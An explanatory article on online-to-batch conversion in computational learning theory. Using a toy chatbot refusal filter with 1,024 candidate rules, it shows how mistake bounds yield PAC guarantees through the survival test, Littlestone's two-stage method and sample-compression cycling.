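# Online-to-batch conversion: turning a limit on mistakes into a guarantee on random data

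## Two ways to count a learner's errors

Online-to-batch conversion is a technique in computational learning theory, which studies what algorithms can learn from examples and how many examples they need. It starts with an algorithm that learns from one example at a time and is guaranteed to make no more than a fixed number of mistakes, even if an opponent picks the examples. The conversion runs this algorithm on random data and outputs a single fixed predictor that, with high probability, will rarely err on further data from the same source.

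The technique is relevant to AI safety because developers often repair a model one failure at a time. Someone finds an input the model handles badly and supplies the right answer, and the developers update the model. If they could prove that the model will never need more than a fixed number of these repairs, a conversion might turn that number into a limit on how often the repaired model fails in ordinary use. Whether this works depends on what each of the two guarantees covers and who can rely on it.

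### A filter with 1,024 candidate rules

Suppose a filter labels each request to a chatbot "allowed" or "refused". Its designers describe each request by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it names a weapon or asks for a private address. They believe the filter should refuse a request exactly when it has at least one feature on a certain list of forbidden features, but they don't know the list. Each of the ten features is either on the list or off it, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, including the empty one, which allows everything.

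These 1,024 rules are the *concept class*, the set of possible labelling rules that the theory assumes contains the true one. The rule that the filter is using at a given moment is its *hypothesis*, which need not come from the class. A problem is *realizable* if some rule in the class labels every input correctly. This is a strong assumption. If weapon names are harmless in questions about history and harmful elsewhere, and no feature records the difference, then no list labels every input correctly, so the problem is not realizable.

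### Mistakes against an adversary

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, set out the mistake-bound model, in which learning proceeds in rounds. In each round the learner receives an input, predicts its label, and then finds out whether the prediction was right. There is no separate training phase, so mistakes count from the first prediction. A single rule from the concept class determines the correct labels in every round.

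An adversary, meaning an imagined opponent who knows the learner's algorithm, chooses everything else: the true rule, the inputs and their order. The *mistake bound* M is the largest number of errors that the learner can make under these conditions. In symbols, for a learner A and a concept class C,

M = max over rules f in C and over all sequences x₁, x₂, … of the number of rounds t with hₜ(xₜ) ≠ f(xₜ),

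where hₜ is the learner's hypothesis in round t. The adversary doesn't even have to commit to f at the start. It can answer "wrong" whenever it likes, so long as some rule in the class fits all the answers it has given. Against a deterministic learner this is no extra power, since the adversary could have worked out every prediction in advance and picked f accordingly.

The halving algorithm is a simple learner with a good bound on mistakes for a finite class. Littlestone traced it, in various forms, to earlier work, including a 1972 paper by Barzdin and Freivald. The algorithm keeps a list of all the rules that fit every answer so far. When a request comes in, it takes a majority vote of those rules on whether to refuse or allow it.

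Suppose the first request has two of the ten features. Of the 1,024 rules, 256 have neither feature on their list and would allow the request; the other 768 would refuse it. The filter refuses. If the correct answer was "allowed", those 768 rules are out and 256 remain. The adversary can do better with a request that has only one feature, because that splits the rules 512 to 512 and a mistake then removes exactly half. It can't do better than that. The filter always sides with at least half of the remaining rules, so each mistake removes at least half of them:

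1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

The true rule always stays on the list, so the count never falls below one, and the filter makes at most ten mistakes. The same argument gives M ≤ log₂|C| for any finite class C.

No learner can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes on this class. The lecture slides *Machine Learning Theory*, which follow notes by Avrim Blum, give the argument for rules of this form. The adversary sends ten requests, each with a different single feature, and declares every prediction wrong. The resulting answers are always consistent with one rule in the class, the list of features whose requests should have been refused. So M = 10, and the running example will be these 1,024 rules with at most ten mistakes.

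The practical drawback of halving is that the learner must store and poll every surviving rule, and a hundred features would give 2¹⁰⁰ rules. For lists of forbidden features, there is a shortcut. The learner starts with all ten features on its list and, after each wrongful refusal, removes every feature that request had. It never wrongly allows a request, because it never removes a feature that belongs on the true list. Each mistake removes at least one feature, so this method, like halving, makes at most ten mistakes.

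A mistake bound limits how many mistakes the filter makes, but not when it makes them. The adversary can repeat one harmless request a million times, with the filter right each time, and then switch to requests that the filter still gets wrong. A filter that has made three mistakes may still make seven more, however long it has gone without one. The bound also depends on realizability. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz point out in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009) that without it there is no finite limit on mistakes, and learning theorists then compare the learner with the best rule in the class.

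### Errors on random inputs

In the other model, examples are drawn at random instead of being chosen by an adversary. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, assumed that they come from an arbitrary probability distribution unknown to the learner. The learner studies a sample, outputs a hypothesis and stops. The learner's error is how often that hypothesis is wrong on new inputs from the same distribution.

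The error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x), where c is the true rule and x is drawn at random from the distribution D. In the modern definition, a *PAC learner* for a concept class is an algorithm that, for every D and every c in the class, takes enough independent labelled draws from D and outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to ε, the error rate the user will accept, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance the user will accept that an unrepresentative sample leads to a hypothesis with error above ε. In the running example, ε = 1% and δ = 5%.

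Valiant's own definition used one number to limit both the error and the chance of failure, though he remarked that two separate numbers would be more precise. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gave a version with separate ε and δ. Valiant also required that the learned program never give a false positive, though it could miss some positive cases. And he required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, which the definition above does not.

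The filter's designers can get a PAC guarantee without a mistake bound. Suppose they collect m random requests with correct labels and pick any of the 1,024 rules that fits them all. A rule with error above 1% fits one random request with probability below 0.99, and fits all m with probability below 0.99ᵐ, which is less than e^(−0.01m). There are at most 1,024 such rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is below 1,024 · e^(−0.01m). This bound falls below 5% at m = 993, so 993 labelled requests are enough for the guarantee.

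The PAC guarantee is about an average. A filter with 1% error that handles a million requests a day may make about 10,000 errors every day, indefinitely, and all of them may fall on one rare kind of request that it always gets wrong. The mistake-bounded filter makes ten errors in total, but only if someone keeps supplying the correct answers. The PAC guarantee also covers only the distribution that supplied the sample. If the *deployment distribution*, the distribution of inputs that the released model receives, differs from it, the 1% no longer applies.

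### Learning only from mistakes

The shortcut with the list of ten features changes its hypothesis only after a mistake, and the conversions rely on this property. Such a learner is called *conservative*, a term that Littlestone credited to David Haussler. Halving, as described above, is not conservative, since it also strikes rules off after correct predictions. But any deterministic learner with a mistake bound can be made conservative without raising the bound. Marmolejo proves this directly in the lecture notes *Online Learning, Mistake Bounds, Perceptron Algorithm*.

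Let A be a learner with mistake bound M. A new learner A′ runs A inside it. Before each round, A′ saves a copy of A's internal state. It then passes the input to A and gives A's prediction as its own. A′ keeps A's update if the prediction was wrong and restores the saved copy if it was right.

Now look at what A has been through at any point in the game. Its state is exactly the state it would have reached on a shorter sequence, consisting only of the inputs on which A′ erred. On that shorter sequence A errs every single time. But the shorter sequence is a perfectly legal one: the true rule labels all of it correctly, and M limits A's mistakes on *every* legal sequence. So it contains at most M inputs, and A′ makes at most M mistakes. ∎

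The proof needs the full adversarial guarantee, because the inputs on which a learner fails are a highly unrepresentative selection, and a guarantee for random inputs would not cover them. A′ ignores whatever it could have learned from its successes, so on a particular sequence it may make more mistakes than A would have. It still never makes more than M, and it uses at most M + 1 different hypotheses, which is eleven in the running example. With so few hypotheses, random data can be used to test each one, and the simplest conversion is based on this.

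### A teacher who supplies counterexamples

Angluin studied a different setting, in which the learner asks a teacher questions. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is the true one. The teacher either says yes or returns a counterexample, an input on which the two rules differ. The teacher may pick any counterexample, and the learner's method has to work for every choice.

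Littlestone showed that learning from equivalence queries is almost the same as learning with a mistake bound. A learner that makes at most M mistakes can propose its current hypothesis as a query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the hypothesis has made a mistake on it, so the learner updates and proposes the new hypothesis. There are at most M counterexamples, so the teacher accepts a hypothesis within M + 1 queries. Conversely, a method that needs at most Q queries can label inputs with its current proposal until it gets one wrong, then treat that input as the teacher's counterexample. This learner makes at most Q mistakes.

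For the filter, that means at most ten counterexamples and an eleventh query to confirm the rule. A learner that uses halving can skip that query, because only one rule is left after ten counterexamples.

Patching an AI model works in much the same way. Developers put forward a model, and testers, users or attackers find an input on which it fails. That input with its right answer is a *correction*, and a model revised after each discovered failure is a *patched model*. The bound on counterexamples holds however the teacher picks them, so we don't have to assume that the people looking for failures search at random or search well. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) make a related case for applying online theory to language models. They argue that learning from one fixed random sample describes only part of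 how these models are developed and used, because developers update them in successive rounds and deploy them in interactive settings.

A team of testers differs from the teacher in an equivalence query, who says yes only when the rule is right on every input. If the testers find no errors, the rule may still have some that they missed. Angluin recognized that human experts may be unable to answer such queries correctly, and proposed checking the rule on random examples instead.

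The number of queries also depends on what the learner may propose. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 distinct requests, so a different class could contain 1,024 rules, each of which refuses exactly one request and allows the rest. If the learner must propose one of these rules, the teacher can answer each wrong proposal with the request it refuses. Each answer eliminates only one rule, so by Angluin's argument the learner may need 1,023 queries. If the learner may instead propose "allow everything", which is not in the class, the only possible counterexample is the request that the true rule refuses, which identifies the rule. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, use the infinite version of this class, where a learner restricted to rules in the class has no mistake bound and an unrestricted learner errs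 once.

### Two dimensions of a concept class

So two classes of 1,024 rules can have very different mistake bounds. The bound is ten for the lists of forbidden features and one for the rules that refuse a single request. The size of a class gives only an upper limit on the number of mistakes. Littlestone found the exact bound by drawing the adversary's plan as a tree.

Take a tiny class. There are three requests, one mild, one medium and one severe, and four filters of increasing strictness:

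| Rule | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow | allow | allow |
| 2 | allow | allow | refuse |
| 3 | allow | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The adversary begins with the medium request and declares the learner's answer wrong. If the correct label is "refuse", rules 3 and 4 remain, and the adversary sends the mild request, on which those two rules differ. If the correct label is "allow", rules 1 and 2 remain, and the adversary sends the severe request. Either way, the learner errs again. The plan can be drawn as a binary tree with the medium request at the root, the mild and severe requests below it, and one rule at the end of each of the four paths.

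In general, a *mistake tree* is a binary tree with an input at each branching point and the two possible labels on the two branches. For every path from the root to the bottom, some rule in the class must agree with all the labels along it. The *Littlestone dimension* of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. Littlestone called it the optimal mistake bound; the present name comes from Ben-David and colleagues. For the four filters, the dimension is 2, since a tree of depth 3 would need eight rules.

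An adversary can force d mistakes on any deterministic learner by walking down a tree of depth d, so no such learner has a mistake bound below the Littlestone dimension. If computing time is unlimited, one algorithm achieves this bound. Like halving, it keeps the rules that fit all past answers and splits them into two groups by the label they give a new input. It then predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, whereas halving predicts the label of the group with more rules.

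To see why that works, suppose the remaining rules have dimension d. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under a new root labelled with the new input would give a tree of depth d + 1. So when the prediction is wrong, the surviving group has dimension at most d − 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and at dimension zero only one rule is left. Littlestone gave an example with nine rules and eight inputs where halving can make three mistakes but the optimal algorithm makes at most two.

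PAC learning of two-label rules has its own measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis or *VC dimension*, which governs how many random examples a learner needs. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling the set, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The four filters shatter the medium request by itself, since some allow it and some refuse it. They shatter no pair, because none refuses a milder request while allowing a more severe one, so their VC dimension is 1.

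The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. Suppose a class shatters the inputs v₁, …, v_k. Build a complete tree of depth k with v₁ at the root, v₂ at both points on the next level, v₃ at all four points below, and so on down. Each path through the tree is then one way of labelling the k inputs, and because the class shatters them, some rule agrees with it. The result is a mistake tree of depth k. For a finite class this gives

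VC dimension ≤ Littlestone dimension ≤ log₂|C|.

In the running example all three are equal to 10, since the lists of forbidden features shatter the ten single-feature requests. For the rules that refuse exactly one of 1,024 requests, the figures are 1, 1 and 10, and for the four filters they are 1, 2 and 2. The two dimensions differ because the adversary can choose each input after seeing the answers so far, whereas shattering concerns a set of inputs fixed beforehand. With the four filters, this freedom lets the adversary force one extra mistake. In some other classes it lets the adversary force infinitely many, so there is no general conversion in the other direction, from a PAC learner to a mistake bound.

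## Keeping the first rule that survives a long test

A general conversion turns a mistake bound into a PAC guarantee, and its simplest form needs little more than a counter. A conservative learner receives random examples one at a time and keeps its hypothesis as long as its answers are right. A long run of right answers is therefore evidence about a single hypothesis, and the conversion outputs the first hypothesis whose run is long enough.

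*Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* (Kearns, Li and colleagues, 1987) describes the method in a survey of early work on Valiant's model. It traces the underlying test to earlier papers, including one by Angluin on learning regular sets. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) calls the method the "longest survivor" technique.

### The procedure

The user needs a learner with a known mistake bound M, a choice of ε and δ, and a supply of random labelled examples.

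1. If the learner is not conservative, make it so.
2. Set k = ln(M/δ)/ε, rounded up to a whole number, and start a counter at zero.
3. Draw a random example and let the learner predict its label.
4. If the prediction is right, add one to the counter. If the counter has reached k, stop and output the current hypothesis.
5. If the prediction is wrong, let the learner update its hypothesis and set the counter back to zero.
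6. Return to step 3.

In the running example, M/δ is 10/0.05 = 200. The natural logarithm of 200 is about 5.3, and dividing it by 0.01 gives k = 530. The filter starts with all ten features on its list, and each wrongful refusal resets the counter to zero. Once the filter has labelled 530 random requests correctly in a row, its designers stop and release it unchanged.

### Why the survivor is probably good

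The claim is that this procedure uses at most (M + 1)k examples and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε.

A conservative learner goes through at most M + 1 hypotheses. Each is tested on at most k examples, because by the k-th it has either made a mistake or passed. The learner therefore uses at most (M + 1)k examples in total, which for the filter is 11 × 530 = 5,830.

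Now call a hypothesis bad if its error is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. The k examples in its test are independent, so it labels all of them correctly with probability below

(1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ e^(−εk) ≤ δ/M.

A filter that errs on more than 1% of requests thus has less than a 0.5% chance of passing. But the learner may try several bad hypotheses, and each gets its own chance to pass by luck. The *union bound* deals with this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. With M bad hypotheses, the sum is at most M · δ/M = δ. ∎

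The sum has M terms, although there may be M + 1 hypotheses, because the learner's hypothesis after M mistakes must be right on every input. As Chan (2021) explains in *Online to PAC conversion*, if it were wrong on any input, an adversary could present that input and force another mistake, exceeding the limit of M. Kanade, in *Mistake-Bounded Learning*, uses the same fact to show that the procedure can stop at the M-th mistake and output the next hypothesis untested. For the filter, this lowers the maximum from 5,830 examples to 5,300.

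### What each assumption does

The proof uses independence when it multiplies k factors of 1 − ε. A hypothesis depends on the examples that led the learner to it, but it is tested only on later examples, which are independent of those. Independence would fail if one user sent 530 nearly identical harmless requests. The filter would pass the test, but its designers would learn about as much as from a single request. In *From Online to Non-i.i.d. Batch Learning*, Tao and Lu (2020) began work on conversions for dependent data because they argue that real samples are seldom independent draws from one distribution.

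Because the algorithm is conservative, all k right answers come from the same hypothesis. The original halving algorithm is not conservative, so a run of 530 right answers could come from many different hypotheses, none of them tested on more than a few requests. Littlestone noted that halving keeps its mistake bound if it eliminates rules only after mistakes, and the procedure can use that version as it is.

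Without realizability, there is no mistake bound, so there is no limit on the number of hypotheses and no perfect hypothesis for the learner to reach. Suppose the ten features leave out something important, so that every possible filter errs on at least 2% of requests. Each hypothesis then has less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of classifying 530 requests in a row correctly. The learner will err, update and restart the test for a very long time, and if it runs long enough, one of its bad hypotheses will pass by luck.

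### When nobody knows the mistake bound

Longer tests for later hypotheses prevent this. Kearns and colleagues gave the i-th hypothesis a test of

(ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)/ε

examples. If it is bad, it passes with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. These allowances are δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, and they add up to no more than δ however many hypotheses the learner tries. The filter's first hypothesis would need to survive 369 requests and its eleventh 1,063, for a total of at most 7,876.

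The user doesn't need to know M to run this version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure never outputs a bad hypothesis, even if no mistake bound holds. The mistake bound only ensures that it eventually outputs something. If the designers are wrong to assume realizability, the procedure will probably never finish, which is safer than releasing a bad filter.

The tests grow steadily longer, so their total length grows roughly with the square of the number of hypotheses. Allowances of δ/(i(i + 1)) for the i-th hypothesis would also add up to at most δ, but they would shrink more slowly, so the test length would grow only with the logarithm of i.

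Angluin used the same test lengths when replacing the teacher's answers to equivalence queries with checks on random examples. Any example the rule gets wrong serves as the counterexample. If the rule gets every example right, the answer counts as "yes", although this is evidence only that the rule's error is at most ε on the distribution the examples came from.

### 5,830 examples against 993

As calculated earlier, the filter's designers need only 993 random requests for the same PAC guarantee if they pick any rule that fits all of those requests. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the general formula, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, where H is the set of rules to choose from. The conversion can need almost six times as many requests because it tests one hypothesis at a time and draws new examples for each, whereas here the designers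 can test all 1,024 rules on a single sample.

The conversion needs fewer examples for some other classes, such as the class in which every rule refuses exactly one request. A learner can learn this class with a single mistake. With M = 1 the test length is 300, so 600 examples are enough, whether the class has 1,024 rules or 2¹⁰⁰. Servedio's formula gives 993 for the smaller class and 7,232 for the larger one, and it gives no limit for an infinite class. This is partly a weakness of the formula, which counts rules. Servedio also describes a more general result that roughly replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension, which is 1 for this class at any size.

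Computing time can matter more than the number of examples. Any finite class has a consistent learner that tries every rule in turn, but this quickly becomes impractical, and for some classes no fast method is likely to exist. Kearns and colleagues describe one such class that is only slightly richer than the running example. Its rules refuse any request that contains either of two combinations of features, say a weapon with an address or a drug with a child's age. Finding such a rule that fits a sample is NP-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The conversion only adds counting to what the learner already does and never searches for a rule that fits a sample, so it turns a fast learner with a modest mistake bound into a fast PAC learner.

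Sometimes the learner can't check whether a rule fits past data. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies people who change their features to get a favourable decision, such as students who retake an admissions test. The learner sees how each person responded to the rule in force at the time but doesn't know what else that person could have done, so it can't tell how they would have responded to a different rule. A chatbot filter has a similar problem if users reword their requests until one gets through.

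The learner cannot choose a rule that fits the data here, but it can still learn from its mistakes. In the easiest case that Shao and colleagues consider, each person can shift their features by up to some personal distance, and the learner sees the original features before it picks a rule. A variant of halving then removes half of the remaining rules at each mistake. The standard conversion turns this into a PAC learner that needs on the order of log|H| · log log|H|/ε examples. The factor log|H| comes from the mistake bound, and log log|H| comes from the longer tests that a larger M requires.

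### Releasing the last hypothesis without a test

The filter is a special case because its designers can use the mistake-driven learner and still need only 993 requests. They run the learner on those requests and release the final list. The list only shrinks and never loses a feature that belongs on it, so once the filter handles a request correctly, it always will. After wrongly refusing a request, it allows that request from then on. The final list therefore fits all 993 requests, so the guarantee for consistent rules applies to it.

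*Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition of this kind, which is that after each update, the set of inputs on which the learner errs must stay the same or shrink. If the final hypothesis has error above ε, so did every hypothesis before it, and each random example had more than an ε chance of causing a mistake. After enough examples, the learner would almost certainly have made more than M mistakes, which the mistake bound rules out. With M = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,700 examples are enough for this argument.

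Most learners don't meet the condition, because an update may replace a good hypothesis with a worse one. In *An Improved Online Reduction from PAC Learning to Mistake-Bounded Learning*, Gretta and Price (2023) point out that one can design a problem and a learner so that the successive hypotheses have any chosen errors, as long as hypothesis M + 1 is perfect. Such a learner could replace an almost perfect hypothesis with a terrible one on the last example in the sample. Anyone who released the last hypothesis would then release the terrible one, but the survival test would almost certainly reject it.

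### Why the maximum is hard to reach

Gretta and Price's main result concerns how many examples the survival test needs. To use all 5,830, the filter would have to go through ten hypotheses that each last for nearly 530 requests and then fail. But a hypothesis that lasts that long is usually good, and therefore likely to pass. Suppose each of the ten errs on one request in 530. Each then has about a 37% chance of passing, so the chance that all ten fail is only about 1%. If each errs on 5% of requests instead, it lasts about 20 requests on average. The ten together use about 200, and the procedure ends after roughly 730 requests.

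Gretta and Price turned this observation into a new bound. With high probability, the procedure needs at most a constant times

(M/ε) · log(M/δ) / log(M/log(1/δ))

examples, where any logarithm below 1 counts as 1. The older analysis gives about (M/ε) · log(M/δ), so the improvement is the division by log(M/log(1/δ)). At δ = 5%, M/ε is multiplied by these factors:

| Mistake bound M | Older analysis | Gretta and Price, before the constant |
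|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 1.3 |

The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so the filter's designers can't use it to improve on the figure of 5,830. Its advantage appears when the mistake bound M is large. As long as δ is not much smaller than some fixed power of 1/M, the number of examples grows in proportion to M/ε, which is the best possible rate.

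The proof divides the hypotheses by how long they are likely to last. In the simplest version, the dividing line is an error of ε/20. A hypothesis with a larger error lasts fewer than 20/ε examples on average, so up to M of them use on the order of M/ε in total. One with a smaller error may use all k examples, but it has at least roughly a 1/√M chance of passing. The procedure is therefore unlikely to test many more than √M of these before one passes, and when M is large, the examples they use in total are few compared with M/ε. These constants are loose. At δ = 5%, an average life of 20/ε is shorter than the full test only when M exceeds about 24 million. To cover every δ, Gretta and Price choose the dividing line more carefully.

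Each hypothesis depends on the mistakes before it, so it is unclear whether the test lengths can be treated as independent. Conservativeness helps again, because the learner updates on the example it got wrong and ignores how many right answers came before. Given the error rates of the successive hypotheses, the time each one lasts is independent of the others, like the number of tosses until a biased coin comes up heads.

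No analysis can improve the bound by more than a constant factor, because for any M, ε and δ, Gretta and Price construct a problem on which the procedure needs that many examples. When M is large, they give the first M hypotheses an error small enough that many of them last a long time, but large enough that they usually fail eventually. With probability greater than δ, none passes early and at least a quarter of them have long runs. If δ is smaller than about e^(−M), the older bound was already right. For the filter, the allowed failure chance would have to be less than about 1 in 22,000.

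For such small values of δ, a two-stage conversion from Littlestone's *From On-Line to Batch Learning* (1989) needs fewer examples, on the order of (M + log(1/δ))/ε. The survival test, however, needs little storage. It keeps one hypothesis, one example and a counter, and discards each example after use. For the filter, this takes about thirty bits: ten for the list, eleven for the current request and its label, and ten for the counter. The conversions that achieve the better rate for every δ must store either many hypotheses or many examples. If each hypothesis were a large AI model, the survival test would need only the current version, while a method that compares hypotheses at the end might have to keep every version.

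## Testing every rule on fresh data, or cycling until no errors remain

The survival test draws new examples for every hypothesis it tries. Littlestone's 1989 conversion leaves all testing until the end, so it can test every hypothesis on the same set of examples.

1. Run a conservative learner on roughly M/ε random examples and store each hypothesis it uses. There are at most M + 1 of them.
2. Draw a fresh sample, with on the order of log(M/δ)/ε examples, and count the errors that each stored hypothesis makes on it.
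3. Output the hypothesis with the fewest errors.

For a filter that makes at most ten mistakes, 5,600 requests in the first stage and 4,500 in the second are enough.

### Why one of the stored hypotheses is good

Suppose every hypothesis in the first stage had an error rate above a third of 1%. The filter would then make more than 18 mistakes on average over 5,600 requests, but the mistake bound is ten.

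An average alone doesn't settle the matter, because the filter might have been lucky. If each round were an independent toss of a coin with a 1 in 300 chance of heads, ten or fewer heads would have a probability of about 2%. The rounds aren't independent, since an early mistake changes the hypothesis and so changes the chance of later mistakes. But as long as every hypothesis is bad, the chance of a mistake in the next round is above 1 in 300 *whatever has happened so far*. So we can imagine a coin with exactly that chance of heads, rigged to land heads only in rounds where the filter errs. Its tosses are independent, and the filter makes at least as many mistakes as there are heads. In general, if m is the number of examples and p the error that separates good hypotheses from bad ones,

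Pr[every hypothesis has error above p] ≤ Pr[at most M heads in m tosses with chance p].

Littlestone proved this step with a version of Chernoff bounds adapted to trials that depend on earlier ones. Chernoff bounds limit how far a count is likely to be from its average.

So a good hypothesis is probably somewhere in the store, but it need not be the last one.

### Why the fresh test finds it

On 4,500 fresh requests, a hypothesis with error below a third of 1% makes fewer than 15 errors on average, and one with error above 1% makes more than 45. The good hypothesis has about a 0.3% chance of making more than 26 errors. Each bad one has about a 0.15% chance of making 26 or fewer, which adds up to 1.5% for ten bad ones. Adding the 2% from the first stage brings the total chance of failure to about 4%, within the 5% the designers accept.

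The test needs fresh requests because the stored hypotheses depend on the old ones. The test also gives the designers some protection if they wrongly assumed realizability. In that case, the first stage may produce no good hypothesis, but the error counts on fresh data will probably reveal that.

### Which logarithm disappears

For the general formula, call a hypothesis good if its error is at most ε/2, and allow each stage a failure chance of δ/2. By a bound on such coin tosses in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning*, the first stage needs at most

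max{4M, 16 ln(2/δ)}/ε

examples. In the second stage, standard Chernoff bounds limit the chance that any one hypothesis lands on the wrong side of 3ε/4 to e^(−εm/32), where m is now the size of the test sample. There are at most M + 1 hypotheses, so

32 ln(2(M + 1)/δ)/ε

examples are enough. The sum is on the order of (M + log M + log(1/δ))/ε, and since log M is smaller than M, this simplifies to

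O((M + log(1/δ))/ε).

The older bound for the survival test, (M/ε) · log(M/δ), multiplies M by a logarithm because every hypothesis may need its own test. Littlestone's conversion draws examples for only one such test, so its bound adds the logarithm to M instead.

The two stages save data only when M is large. With M = 1,000 and the same ε and δ, about 247,000 examples are enough for the two stages, while the survival test may need up to 992,000. For the filter, the two stages take 10,100 requests and the survival test takes at most 5,830, because comparing a fairly good hypothesis with a bad one takes more data than checking whether a hypothesis makes no errors.

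A fast online learner also gives a fast batch learner. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) restates the theorem with a running time. If the learner takes time t per round and the conversion uses N examples, the total time is on the order of t · N · log N. The paper also applies the theorem in reverse to show that if no fast algorithm can PAC-learn a class from few examples, then no fast online learner for that class can have a small mistake bound, even if a slow one makes only one mistake.

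### Cycling through one sample

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, gave a theorem that leads to a simpler conversion with no separate test sample:

1. Draw n random labelled examples and keep them.
2. Run a conservative learner through them in order.
3. If it made a mistake during that pass, go through the same examples again, starting from the current hypothesis.
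4. After a pass without mistakes, stop and output the hypothesis.

Cycling through the sample stops after at most M + 1 passes. The repeated sample is one long sequence that the true rule labels correctly, so the learner makes at most M mistakes on it in total, and every pass except the last contains at least one mistake.

The output fits all n examples, but a bad hypothesis that has adapted to them might fit them too. Earlier, we handled this by counting the 1,024 rules. Here the learner may use hypotheses from outside the class, so we count its possible outputs instead. A conservative learner's hypothesis depends only on the examples it got wrong and their order. With at most ten mistakes on n examples, there are roughly n¹⁰ such sequences, and at most that many outputs. A union bound over these outputs shows that about 9,400 requests are enough. In general, this argument reintroduces a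 factor of log n multiplying M.

### A few examples that determine the output

Learning theorists call a method of this kind a *sample compression scheme*. One procedure selects a few examples from the sample, and another reconstructs the predictor from those examples alone. The scheme is *stable* if removing any of the unselected examples does not change the predictor.

Cycling is stable. It selects the examples on which the learner erred, and there are at most M of them. A conservative learner changes its hypothesis only when it errs, so if we delete an example that it got right on every pass, it still makes the same mistakes in the same order and ends with the same hypothesis.

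Bousquet and colleagues showed that stability removes the factor of log n. For the filter, they divide the sample into 20 equal blocks. At most ten examples determined the output, so some ten blocks contain all of them. By stability, the filter would have reached the same hypothesis from those ten blocks alone. The other ten blocks, half the sample, therefore serve as a fresh test, and the hypothesis labels every request in them correctly.

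Nobody knows beforehand which ten blocks will matter, so the proof takes a union bound over all possible choices. There are 184,756 of them, however large the sample is. In general there are 2M blocks and fewer than 4ᴹ choices, and for each choice a hypothesis with error above ε passes its test with probability below e^(−εn/2). The total is at most δ when

n ≥ 2(M ln 4 + ln(1/δ))/ε. ∎

This is the same rate as Littlestone's. The exact theorem adds 2M examples, because the blocks may not divide evenly, and gives 3,392 requests for the filter.

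The theorem applies beyond online learning. For example, a support vector machine separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap, and a few points at the edge of the gap determine its position. Bousquet and colleagues used stability to determine, up to a constant factor, how many examples this method needs, a question that had been open since 1974.

An earlier conversion, from Zhivotovskiy's *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (2017), also relied on stability but gave a weaker bound. It labels a new input by sorting the sample and running the learner on the examples that come before that input in the order. This needs on the order of M · log(1/δ)/ε examples, so requiring greater confidence multiplies the number of examples instead of adding to it.

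### Counting mistakes instead of limiting them beforehand

*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* extends the cycling conversion to learners with no known mistake bound. The user counts the mistakes that the learner makes before its first clean pass. Call this number k. If k is less than n/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the output is at most

2/(n − 2k) · (k ln 4 + ln((k + 1)(k + 2)/δ)).

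The proof applies the earlier theorem once for every possible k, allowing a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)) each time. These probabilities add up to δ, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the value of k.

Suppose the filter cycles through 3,392 requests and makes only three mistakes. Its designers can then guarantee an error of at most 0.6%, compared with 1% using the fixed bound of M = 10 mistakes. If the filter makes all ten, the new formula gives about 1.3%, which is slightly worse than the guarantee from M.

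This version requires only that the learner eventually get through the sample without a mistake, not that the concept class contain the true rule. The examples must still be independent random draws, because the blocks that did not determine the output have to serve as fresh test data.

The perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, draws a straight boundary between two groups of points and shifts it after each mistake. If all points lie within distance r of the origin and some boundary separates the groups with a margin of γ on each side, it makes at most (r² + 1)/γ² mistakes. With r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 200. The user can't know this limit in advance because the margin depends on the data, but the cycling conversion still gives a guarantee for the final boundary.

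### What each method has to store

Gretta and Price compare the conversions by how much data and memory they need. The table adds figures for the filter, calculated from the bounds above.

| Method | Examples needed, up to a constant factor | Examples for the filter | Hypotheses stored | Examples stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival test | (M/ε) · log(M/δ) / log(M/log(1/δ)) | 5,830 | 1 | 1 |
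| Two stages | (M + log(1/δ))/ε | 10,100 | 11 | 1 |
| Two stages, test sample drawn first | (M + log(1/δ))/ε | 10,100 | 2 | 4,500 |
| Cycling | (M + log(1/δ))/ε | 3,392 | 1 | 3,392 |

The third row shows a variant of Littlestone's conversion. It draws the test sample at the start, scores each hypothesis on that sample as soon as the learner produces it, and keeps only the current hypothesis and the best one so far.

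Cycling needs the fewest requests here but more computation than the survival test, which makes one prediction per request. If cycling took eleven passes, the filter would make 37,312 predictions. The two-stage method could require 55,100, most of them in the final test of eleven hypotheses.

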